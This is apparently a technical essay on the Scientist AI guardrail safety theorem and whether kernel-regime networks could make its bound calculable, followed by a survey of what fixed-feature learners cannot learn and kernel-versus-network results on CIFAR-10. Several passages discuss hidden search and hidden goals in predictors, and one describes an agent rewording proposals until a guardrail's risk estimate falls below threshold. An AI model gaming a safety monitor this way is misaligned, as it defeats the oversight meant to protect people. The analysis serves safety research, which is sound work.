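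Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. Their definition considers every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails for a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right each turn, and published forecasts affect which way it goes. A predictor that respects the exchange of left and right can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 has to come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side. It could still steer the marker towards 0, which the exchange leaves where it is. They call invariant training a strong requirement and say it is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

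The designers specify a harmful event, which has some probability p. Under the theorem's definition, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the event's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. The definition depends only on the predictor's effects, so it applies whether the predictor's errors come from a hidden search or from something else.

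The next step is to sort all possible predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training error. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

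To prove this, Bengio and colleagues multiply the chance that training lands in each band by the fraction of that band's predictors that are dangerous after training, then add up the results. Each fraction is at most C_bad times its value before training, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

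The proof is valid, but its result depends on the two quantities, and Bengio and colleagues don't prove that either is small. They acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They must also assume that the exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail.

They expect a small C_bad because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. For R_shell, they use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose serious harm requires the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also suggest looking for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands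 as a test. Finding many would refute a small R_shell, but finding none would not prove that R_shell is small.

It is least plausible that the errors are independent when a hidden search causes them, because a search with a slightly wrong criterion could make all 10,000 errors through that single fault. R_shell also covers the rare random networks that happen to have low training error, and these must be competent somehow. If search is a compact way of being competent, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, searching networks could make up a substantial fraction of a low-error band. The compression argument is therefore still a problem for the theorem, since it gives a reason to doubt that R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues respond that a harmful pattern of errors is rare whatever produces it, because a predictor can err in so many harmless ways. But they concede that the estimate weakens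 if the harmful errors have little effect on training error.

### Could the kernel regime make the bound calculable?

The kernel regime would supply some of what Bengio and colleagues' theorem lacks, though they do not consider this possibility. An infinitely wide network's initial outputs follow a Gaussian process, and training on squared error transforms them linearly. The trained outputs therefore follow a Gaussian process too, and its mean and covariance have a closed form at every moment of training. This lets one calculate how much training raises the probability of a given error.

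Take the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and the training points 0 and 1 again. Suppose the output is the log-odds that an action is harmful, and both training examples are safe actions with log-odds of −4, or about 2%. For simplicity, assume the kernel is also the covariance of the initial outputs. Before training, the chance that the network assigns the action at x = 0.5 log-odds below −3 (about 5%) is 0.135%. After training, it is almost 100%, about 740 times as high. At x = 4, far from both examples, the chance rises only from 0.135% to 0.148%.

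If the action at 0.5 is in fact harmful, training has made a dangerous answer almost certain without search or any reward for causing harm. A full calculation of C_bad would make the same comparison within each loss band, but the example shows that a kernel-like network doesn't automatically have a small C_bad. It also shows that enrichment can be highest for questions that resemble the training data.

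The calculation would be hard to apply to a real inference network. The definition of a dangerous predictor depends on the exact posterior and on the effects of a whole deployment, and no one can compute either. Developers could use a substitute, such as the share of known harmful actions that the network rates as safe, but they could then estimate that share directly by sampling from the trained distribution, without needing C_bad or R_shell. The closed form also doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for such a network.

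The theorem also has a continuity condition, which requires that training never give a positive probability to a set of predictors that had probability zero at the start. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach) describes earlier proofs that very wide networks can reach zero training error exponentially fast while their weights hardly move. Once the fit is exact, every trained network gives the required answer at every training point. A randomly initialized network does so with probability zero, so the condition fails and C_bad may not exist.

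Stopping training earlier or rounding the outputs to a fixed number of digits restores the condition, but C_bad could still be enormous. In the two-point example, by the time ηt = 10, training has shrunk the area covered by the possible pairs of outputs at the two training points by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. This factor grows exponentially with the number of training examples. The shrinkage need not favour dangerous predictors, but someone would have to show that it doesn't.

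Consequence invariance might be easier to check. The kernel updates treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike if the relabelling leaves all similarity scores unchanged and maps the training set onto itself. An ordinary measure of text similarity would probably fail this test, since "heads" and "tails" appear in different contexts, but developers could measure how badly it fails before training.

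*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* asks whether kernel theory could prove that a network is very unlikely to learn a bounded tree search. The post concludes that alignment researchers can learn little from the theory so far, because it is hard to express concepts such as deception in terms of a kernel's patterns. A more basic obstacle is that the Gaussian process describes which functions training is likely to produce, and the same function can be computed with or without a search. Ruling out search therefore requires looking at how the network computes its features.

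### Search inherited from another network

The kernel argument fails if the features come from a network already trained in the ordinary way. Researchers have found signs of planning in some trained networks. If such a network supplies the kernel, comparing two questions means running the network on both, which also runs any search it contains. Training the coefficients can't remove that search, and can give its results more influence.

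Developers would have a good reason to use such a kernel, because the tangent kernel taken from a trained network often performs as well as the full network or better (Kelly, Malamud and Xu, 2025). They could therefore wrongly conclude that it offers the safety of a kernel method without losing capability.

It can also be hard to tell whether a kernel is learned. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) showed that a network that learns features can still end up as a kernel machine. This happens if the tangent kernel changes shape early in training, while it is small and before the error has fallen much, and afterwards only grows in scale. Someone who started monitoring the network only when the error began to fall would see a kernel of constant shape and might wrongly conclude that the features had never changed.

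### Plans without planning

A kernel that performs no search can still reproduce the results of a search. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, one could train a kernel-like network on a million chess positions and the moves that a chess engine chose for them. The network would return good moves for positions similar enough to those, although only the engine had searched.

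Scientist AI's training data would contain many results of this kind, such as records of what companies, criminals and other AI systems did to get what they wanted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a predictive model may end up predicting the output of a malign AI, possibly without its users knowing. Marking such output as something a particular source said, as the 2026 design does, should help. But this changes what the network has to predict, so it would help a network that learns features just as much.

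A kernel-like copy of a planner is less dangerous than the planner itself in one respect. A planner can work out new actions that serve its objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations. The copy can only answer by similarity to its training data, and far from that data its answers stop serving any consistent aim. Close to the data, however, it reproduces the planner's biases along with its skill. If the planner's outputs systematically understated a certain risk, the copy's answers will too.

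### Harmful errors without a search

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety theorem, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. It applies this argument to hidden goals, not to one-off honest mistakes. A kernel-like network would have less room for hidden goals, but it might make more honest mistakes. If enough of those mistakes were in the same direction, the network would be dangerous by the theorem's definition.

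Smoothness makes this more likely, because a smooth network that underestimates the harm of one action will tend to underestimate it for similar actions. Suppose that the errors in 10,000 harm estimates follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The chance that every estimate is too low is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (less than 10⁻³⁰¹⁰) if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10,001 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. An estimate that is slightly too low won't necessarily get a harmful action past the guardrail, but the example shows that the argument for a tiny R_shell depends heavily on the errors being independent.

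Someone can also look for the network's errors on purpose. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that makes a network give the wrong output. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) proves that wide networks in the lazy regime remain vulnerable to adversarial examples even when they are guaranteed to generalize well. An attacker can find the alteration in a single step by moving the input in the direction that most increases the error.

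This matters for a guardrail because the AI it guards may be able to search even if the guardrail can't. An agent could keep rewording a proposal until the estimated risk fell below the threshold. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't carry over directly, since their attack uses the network's gradients, which an agent might not have, and text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Limiting the number of attempts would also help. Still, the absence of search inside the network gives no protection against this attack.

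### Starting from even odds

One defence against false "safe" answers is to start the network with log-odds near zero, so that it initially gives every statement a probability of about 50%. Bengio and colleagues point out that a dangerous "safe" answer requires log-odds well below zero, so such answers are rarer at initialization. This benefit should last longer in a kernel-like network. If its kernel fades with distance, its answers to unfamiliar questions stay near 50% after training, and a 50% chance of serious harm is more than enough reason to block an action.

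This doesn't help with questions close to the training data, as the example with the harmful action at 0.5 shows. It also doesn't work for kernels that grow with distance, like those of ReLU networks without bias terms, since they can extrapolate to very low log-odds. One way to put a network in the kernel regime is to enlarge its output, but this also enlarges the random initial outputs, so engineers would have to subtract them to start near zero.

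A more serious problem is that the guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Under the 2026 rule, it blocks an answer only if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose the true risk is 30% with release and 0.1% without. The log-odds are about −0.8 and −6.9, so the difference is 6.1, and with a sensible threshold the guardrail would block the answer. But if both questions are unfamiliar to a kernel-like network, it puts both risks at 50%. The difference is then zero, so the guardrail releases the answer.

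The default is cautious only if the network predicts confidently that withholding an answer is safe but is uncertain whether releasing it is. That may be uncommon, because the two questions differ only in whether the system answers, and a smooth kernel will usually treat them as very similar. If their similarity is 0.99 and each has a similarity of 1 with itself, their log-odds before training typically differ by only about 0.14. Training on pairs of questions that differ in this way could teach the network to separate them, but only in cases similar to those pairs.

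The Scaffold could instead set a separate limit on the predicted risk of releasing an answer, so that a 50% risk would block the answer whatever the comparison showed. It could also use the Gaussian-process variance to recognize questions far from the training data and withhold answers to them. Either rule would make the guardrail refuse more often, especially on new scientific questions.

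## What can a learner with fixed features not learn at reasonable cost?

The fixed features that leave a kernel-like network little room for search also make some very simple rules hard to learn. The standard example is sparse parity, where each of d inputs is on or off and the label depends on whether an even or an odd number of k of them are on. The learner isn't told which k inputs matter. Suppose the plants of some species differ in 50 genetic variants, and a trait appears exactly when a plant carries an odd number of four particular variants. That rule takes one sentence to state if you know the four variants, but a learner has to work it out from example plants.

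### Counting the possible rules

Each input is −1 if it is on and +1 if it is off. The label is the product of k hidden inputs out of d, so it is −1 when an odd number of them are on. Each choice of k inputs gives a different rule, so there are C(d, k) rules.

Any two of these rules are orthogonal, meaning their product averages zero over all possible inputs. For example, multiplying x₁x₂x₃x₄ by x₁x₂x₃x₅ leaves x₄x₅, because each squared variable equals 1. Over all inputs, x₄x₅ is +1 exactly as often as −1. A predictor that has learned one rule perfectly is therefore no better than chance on any other.

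A kernel prediction is a weighted sum of n similarity functions, one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. So every prediction the method can make lies in an n-dimensional space that is settled before anyone looks at the labels. Let e₁ to eₙ be functions that span this space, orthogonal to each other and each with a mean square of 1. The best predictor in the space captures a share of a rule's variance equal to the sum of the rule's squared correlations with e₁ to eₙ. For any one of these functions, the squared correlations with all the rules add up to at most 1, just as the squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 do. The shares for all the rules together therefore add up to at most n, which gives

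average share of variance captured ≤ n / C(d, k)

If four of 50 inputs matter, there are 230,300 possible rules, so a kernel method trained on 10,000 examples can capture at most about 4.3% of the variance on average. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) expresses the same limit in terms of data. To guarantee a mean squared error of ε on every rule, a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)C(d, k) examples. For an error of 10%, that is about 207,000 examples when four inputs matter and about 14 million when six do.

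The bound applies to every kernel, regardless of the network's width or how long it trains. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that a network in the kernel regime can't learn parities from few examples, even if it is made larger or trained longer. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) show in *The merged-staircase property* that if the network has fewer features than examples, the number of features replaces n in the bound. A kernel designed for one rule could learn that rule quickly, but its designer would already have to know the rule.

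### Finding the rule by trying subsets

Picking one rule out of 230,300 takes only about 18 bits of information, and each example can supply nearly one bit. If a learner could test every subset of four inputs, each random example would rule out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 18 examples, fewer than one wrong subset would remain on average, and after 30, the chance that any remained would be about 1 in 5,000.

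But testing subsets is a search, the kind of process that a kernel-like design is meant to keep out of the network. If training finds the four variants, the finished network only has to multiply four known inputs to answer a question, without searching. If the relevant inputs change from question to question and the network has to identify them from evidence supplied with each one, it needs a procedure for finding them within its own computation.

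With error-free labels, that procedure can avoid trying subsets one at a time. Each example gives a linear equation in 50 unknowns (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), and Gaussian elimination solves the system from little more than 50 examples. A few wrong labels are enough to make this method fail.

An experimenter who can choose the inputs has an even easier way. She starts from one plant and switches a single variant at a time. The trait changes only when she switches one of the four that matter, so 51 plants are enough to identify them. A kernel method with fixed similarities, trained on the same 51 plants, would capture at most 0.02% of the variance on average, because the bound holds even when someone chooses the inputs in advance.

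### A kernel and a network on the same parities

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares the tangent kernel of a deep network with an ordinary two-layer network of 512 ReLU units, trained for 3,000 passes through the data. The table below shows their test errors, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The fifth column follows from the counting bound.

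| Inputs | Hidden inputs | Possible rules | Examples | Lowest average error the bound allows | Kernel's error | Network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
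| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The ratio of the two errors runs from about 16 in the last row to about 3 million in the fourth, so Ganguli and Constantinescu's summary of the gap as four to six orders of magnitude fits only some of the rows. The comparison also slightly favours the network, because they kept the best of its three training runs and did not tune the kernel's settings on this task. But tuning could not have changed the last row much, since no kernel can get the average error there below 0.98.

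The kernel does even worse than the bound requires. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) gives the likely reason. With a limited number of examples, a kernel method learns the part of a target that matches the kernel's strongest patterns and essentially none of the rest. The tangent kernel's strongest patterns are those that involve few inputs. With 30 inputs, 4,526 patterns involve three inputs or fewer, and 27,405 involve four. Ten thousand examples are enough for the first group but far too few for the second, so the kernel learns nothing about a parity of four. Its error begins to fall only in the second row, where the examples outnumber the possible rules.

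A kernel-like inference network trained on the plants would therefore give almost every new plant close to a 50% chance of having the trait. It would avoid being confidently wrong, but it would learn almost nothing, even though the data contain far more than enough information to determine the answer.

### Polynomials and single directions

Parity is an extreme case, but the counting argument also covers smoother targets. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) finds that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where d is large, the number of examples limits a kernel method in the same way that the number of neurons limits a network with fixed features. Roughly d examples are enough to learn the linear part of a target, d² for the quadratic part and d³ for the cubic part.

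A learner with fixed features can need far more examples than necessary when the target has a simple form that its kernel can't exploit. In a single-index model, the output depends on only one weighted sum of the input variables, f(x) = g(u · x) for some direction u. With d = 50 input variables, 50 numbers describe that direction. But an ordinary kernel depends only on the angle between two input vectors, so it can't favour one direction over the others. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that such a kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to learn the degree-k part of g.

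The constant in that proof is so small that for k = 4 the bound rules nothing out until d reaches several million. A counting argument gives a more useful figure. A sphere in 50 dimensions has 291,550 independent degree-4 patterns, and averaging over all possible directions shows that 10,000 examples let the learner capture at most 3.4% of the degree-4 part. This limit is about the same as for parity, although the target is now a smooth polynomial. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), among others, proved that networks that learn features have an advantage on such targets.

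### Targets with steps to climb

A network that changes its features gains most when part of the answer is visible before the rest. Take a target with four unknown inputs out of 50:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

For a fixed-feature method, the last term is as hard to learn as a parity of four inputs, because the method still has to allow for every set of four inputs. Such a method needs on the order of dᴰ examples to learn any target of degree D whose relevant inputs are unknown, according to *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), also by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz.

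A network can instead learn the terms in order. The first input, x₁, is correlated with the label on its own, so gradient descent increases the weights on it. Once some units respond to x₁, gradient descent can pick up the effect of x₂ in combination with it, and so on up to x₄. Each stage requires finding one new input among at most 50, rather than one of 230,300 possible sets of four. Targets like this are called staircases. A target has the merged-staircase property, roughly, if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input to those in earlier terms. Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn a target efficiently by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data).

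Their later paper measures the difficulty of a target by its leap, the largest number of new inputs that the network must find at once. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reports that learning takes about d examples for a leap of 1 and about dᵏ⁻¹ for a larger leap of k. The staircase above has a leap of 1, while a pure parity of four inputs has a leap of 4.

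The steps can also come from the data instead of the rule. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses parities of k hidden inputs, which all agree in half of the examples. In those examples, each hidden input is strongly correlated with the label, so the first gradient step picks out the hidden inputs. The rest of training turns their sum into a parity. On the same data, a linear predictor with N fixed features and weights of total size B has a classification loss of at least 1/2 − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2). A loss well below 1/2 therefore requires N or B to grow exponentially with k.

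*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network can find the k hidden inputs that determine the label even when they correlate only weakly with it. In a small fraction α of the examples, every input averages 1/2 instead of 0. Within that fraction, a hidden input has a correlation of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ with the label, while an irrelevant input has a correlation of only 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. One gradient step is enough to tell them apart, and the network then has zero error. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1/2. The network's tangent kernel can reduce that error by at most α/2, and no kernel of reasonable size does much better.

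The network in this proof had a built-in component that multiplied the inputs it selected, so training only had to select them. Malach and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary two-layer network to compute the parity of seven inputs out of 128, without telling it which seven. It learned the parity when some of the examples were biased, although no kernel with as many features as the network's tangent kernel could do much better than guessing.

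They also proved a result in the other direction. If a network initially outputs zero everywhere and gradient descent succeeds, its initial tangent kernel must have at least a small advantage over guessing. This would apply to an inference network that starts from even odds, since its log-odds begin at zero. The kernel would therefore have some advantage on anything such a network learns, but it cannot build on that advantage by learning new features.

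### Where gradient descent pays too

Without steps, ordinary networks also need many examples to learn parity. If the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the inputs are evenly distributed, the label is uncorrelated with any one, two or three of the four variables. A network that has found three of them therefore predicts no better than one that has found none. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* collects results for gradient-trained networks, most of which require between dᵏ⁻¹ and dᵏ⁺¹ examples. For d = 50 and k = 4, ignoring constants, this is between 125,000 and about 300 million. The kernel needs about 200,000, which is within that range.

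The obstacle affects statistical query algorithms, a wide class of methods that learn only from approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent mostly works this way too. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) notes that small two-layer networks can represent every parity, yet no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn parities in general. So a network may be able to represent a rule that its training is unlikely to find.

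This seems to conflict with the table, where a network learned a parity of four from 5,000 examples. But most of the guarantees concern training that uses each example once, while Ganguli and Constantinescu went through the same examples 3,000 times. Their network needed less data because it used more computation. Edelman and colleagues similarly describe how a wider network can make up for a smaller dataset. A kernel method can't use extra computation to make up for missing examples, because the counting bound depends on the number of examples and not on computation. Computation is limited too. With 25 hidden inputs out of 50, there are about 126 trillion possible rules, and neither approach is likely to find the right one.

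### Composition with a single input

The results so far depend on having many inputs. Ganguli and Constantinescu also asked whether a kernel has trouble with a target that has only one input but many layers of structure. Their example starts with a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function L times in a row, each time to the previous output, gives a sawtooth with 2ᴸ⁻¹ peaks. A small network, with L layers of two units each, computes the sawtooth exactly. But the strength of the tangent kernel's patterns falls with the square of their frequency, so rapid oscillation is very hard for it to learn.

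Their theorem shows that kernel regression needs on the order of 4ᴸ examples to learn the sawtooth, while the best possible method for networks of this size needs at most about L⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For L = 12, 4ᴸ is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000.

The figure of 4ᴸ is too high because the proof takes the worst error over all functions with the same norm as the sawtooth and treats it as the error on the sawtooth itself. Standard theory for this kernel gives a requirement on the order of 2ᴸ, roughly the number of points needed to trace a wave with 2ᴸ⁻¹ peaks. That is still exponential in L, but ignoring constants, 2ᴸ overtakes L⁴ only when L exceeds 16. The paper's proof for parity uses the same step, but its conclusion still holds because the counting bound already gives exponential growth in k.

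Gradient descent did not benefit from the sawtooth's compact form either. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained networks of different depths and widths with several methods, and from L = 5 onwards they all ended up predicting a constant. The theorem compares the kernel with an ideal learner, and nobody has shown that a trained network can match that learner.

On smooth targets (cosine waves with up to five half-periods), the kernel and the network both reached very small errors, and the kernel's lead grew with more data. With 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was around 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for a network with 2,048 units. With only 50 examples of the slowest wave, the network had the lower error, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. So a kernel-like network is at no real disadvantage when the answer varies slowly with a few known quantities.

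### Does the gap depend on the distribution of inputs?

All of these comparisons depend on assumptions about the input distribution. An inference network would get questions from a mixture that nobody can describe in advance, so a result that doesn't need such assumptions would be useful. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked as an open problem whether anything that gradient descent on an ordinary network can learn under every input distribution is also learnable by a linear model.

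Two papers from the autumn of 2026 concluded that a kernel-like inference network would not be capable enough for Scientist AI. Both use rules on m³ inputs, divided into m known blocks of m² inputs each. Each block has one condition, such as "input 2 is on and input 7 is off", and the label is positive if at least one block's condition holds. The papers measure how hard these rules are for a learner with fixed features by dimension complexity, the smallest number of features from which a linear predictor can reproduce the labels of every rule in the class on every input. For these rules, dimension complexity grows at least exponentially with m.

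Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, gave a statistical query algorithm whose complexity grows much more slowly, roughly as 2 to the power m^(2/3). If the label is positive about half the time, at least one of the m conditions must hold in at least 1/(3m) of cases. The label is positive whenever that condition holds, so the condition by itself predicts better than chance, whatever the distribution. The algorithm looks for such a condition in each block and then uses boosting, a standard way of combining many weak predictors into an accurate one.

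*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) achieves nearly the same efficiency with a two-layer ReLU network. Training starts with a single step on the hidden layer that uses only the signs of the gradients and adds random noise to the units. By chance, the noise leaves some units active on just a few positive examples. After the step, these units count how many inputs in a block differ from what those examples have in common. Training then freezes the hidden layer and adjusts only the output weights. One step of feature learning followed by an ordinary linear method is therefore enough for the separation.

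No experiments support the theorem, and several of its assumptions favour the network. The wiring follows the known blocks, and the proof needs the added noise. The theorem also guarantees an advantage only at enormous sizes. Even if every unstated constant were 1, its upper bound on the resources the network needs would drop below 2ᵐ only for m above about 100 million, which means more than 10²⁴ inputs. The network may need far fewer resources than this bound, but the theorem doesn't show this.

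Dimension complexity is also a strict standard, because it requires exact labels for every rule in the class. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, proved that if gradient descent can learn a class of rules under every input distribution, then random features can approximate most rules in the class, using a number of features polynomial in the size of the network and the length of its training. This doesn't contradict the results on dimension complexity, because approximating most rules is easier than reproducing all of them exactly. Their proof uses statistical query complexity, so its conclusion should extend to Patel's rules.

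This makes the autumn results less alarming for an inference network than they first appear. The large practical gaps arise when the data contain hints that gradient descent can follow but fixed features can't build on, and whether such hints exist depends on the data distribution.

### Laws built from simple parts

Many scientific laws combine a few simple operations, and a kernel may still be able to learn them. A law that relates a few known quantities smoothly, as the gas law relates pressure to volume and temperature, is more like the cosine waves than like parity. A law is harder for a kernel to learn when a few relevant quantities are hidden among many candidates and their effect depends on the combination, as when several genes jointly determine a trait.

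Kernel methods need even more examples when the parts are stacked in layers. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) studies targets with L layers of simple operations, which are polynomials of degree 2ᴸ⁻¹ in d inputs. It proves that for at least 99% of the targets in its class, every kernel method needs more than C(d, 2ᴸ⁻¹)/1,000 examples to reach even a modestly small error. With 50 inputs and four layers, that is about 537,000 examples. A deep network can learn the same targets with a number of examples that is polynomial in d.

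These examples are built to be hard for kernels, so benchmarks on natural data are a better guide to how often the difficulty arises. Scientists also usually learn a law in parts. They isolate factors and measure and name intermediate quantities, and each of these steps lets them learn part of the law before they know all of it.

Intermediate measurements would help a kernel-like network too. Suppose the records of the 50-variant plants included two chemical markers, one determined by the parity of the first two relevant variants and the other by the parity of the remaining two. Each marker has only 1,225 possible pairs, so a kernel method could learn it from a few thousand examples. The trait is then the product of the two markers. The full rule would take more than 200,000 examples to learn in one piece, but it becomes practical to learn once someone has identified the parts. A network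 with fixed features can't identify them by itself.

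## How do kernel-like networks perform on real data?

A direct test on natural data is to train a network in the ordinary way and compare it with the kernel of the same architecture at infinite width. Most of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Classifying photographs is very different from scientific inference, but it allows a controlled comparison, and the main experiments, from 2019 to 2023, are detailed enough to show where the kernel performs worse.

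### The gap on CIFAR-10

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) worked out how to compute the exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the ordinary networks without aids such as weight decay or altered copies of the images. The kernel classified 77.4% of the test images correctly and the network 82.9%, when both had 11 layers and a final step that averages over all positions in the image.

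Depth helped the network much more than the kernel. Without the averaging step, the kernel beat the network by 64.5% to 60.0% at three layers, but the network beat the kernel by 75.6% to 64.1% at 21 layers. St-Arnaud and colleagues give one theoretical reason to expect trouble with very deep kernels. They explain that, for fully connected networks, the kernel predictor loses its ability to tell unseen inputs apart as depth goes to infinity. They prove that it stays useful if depth grows slowly enough with the amount of data and training stops at a suitable time.

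Better kernels soon narrowed the gap. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% accuracy, partly by preprocessing the images with filters made from random image patches. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reached 89.8% with a kernel computed from pixels and a training set that included a mirror image of every photograph. A network with the same ten-layer architecture reached 93.4% when trained on the same mirrored data, and 96.0% when training also used random crops and blanked-out patches. On a newer and harder set of 2,000 test images, the kernel lost 11.5 percentage points and the network trained on mirrored data lost 8.6.

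These kernels owe much of their accuracy to human design. An ordinary Gaussian kernel, which compares images pixel by pixel, got only 57.4%. The convolutional kernels are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object's exact position matters little. They also depend more on preprocessing than the network does. When Shankar and colleagues left out a step that removes correlations between pixels, the accuracy of their five-layer kernel fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while the network's fell only from 89.8% to 87.8%. A kernel-like inference network would need an equally good measure of similarity for questions about chemistry, software, markets and everything else, and someone would have to design it before training.

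*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports a case where kernels outperform trained networks. For fully connected networks, which have no built-in knowledge of images, the tangent kernel reached 58% accuracy, while networks trained with a small learning rate and no other aids reached 46% to 48%. Averaging the outputs of 64 such networks closed the gap, so the single networks were worse mainly because of random variation between training runs. But the kernel's advantage depended on restricting the network. With altered copies of the images, weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping, the fully connected network reached 69.4%, while the best kernel, which also used altered copies, reached 62.4%. A large learning rate and weight decay are two of the practices that take a network out of the kernel regime.

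The networks in these experiments had a data advantage, because they could train on a freshly altered copy of each image on every pass. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues tested how much this mattered by enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies and spreading the kernel computation over many machines. Their best kernel reached 91.2% accuracy, then the highest published for a pure kernel method. The table compares their kernels with networks that Lee and colleagues and Shankar and colleagues had trained on altered copies.

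| Architecture | Kernel's accuracy | Network's accuracy | Kernel's errors for each network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% | 1.2 |
| Convolutional, no averaging | 81.3% | 85.6% | 1.3 |
| Convolutional, with averaging | 91.2% | 96.0% | 2.2 |

The gap in percentage points is about the same in each row, but the ratio of errors is highest for the best architecture, where the kernel makes more than twice as many mistakes. For a guardrail, the number of mistakes matters more than the gap in percentage points.

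Adlam and colleagues got a better result for the kernel with CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images made by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. After training on 1.6 million of these, the kernel classified 89.1% of the real test images correctly. A standard 18-layer network trained on images from the same collection got 89.0%.

### Why the slope matters more than the gap

Test error often follows a power law in the number of training examples n:

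error ≈ a × n^(−β)

The exponent β is the steepness of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) measured it for a convolutional network that distinguished synthetic images of dogs and horses. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width tangent kernel, and 0.185 for the tangent kernel of the actual, finite network.

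Suppose that a network and an infinite-width kernel with these exponents both have an error of 10% after 1,000 examples. After a million examples, the network's error is 10% × 1,000^(−0.307), or 1.2%, and the kernel's is 2.3%. The kernel needs about 21 million examples to match the network's 1.2%. To reach 0.1%, the network needs about 3.3 billion examples and the kernel about 2.5 trillion, roughly 750 times as many. The kernel's disadvantage therefore grows with the accuracy required.

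A comparison at one dataset size can even favor the method that does worse with more data. If the kernel had an error of 8% at 1,000 examples and the network had 10%, the network would catch up at about 11,000 examples and lead from then on. An inference network for Scientist AI would train on far more data than that, and a method with a shallower slope falls further behind as the data grow.

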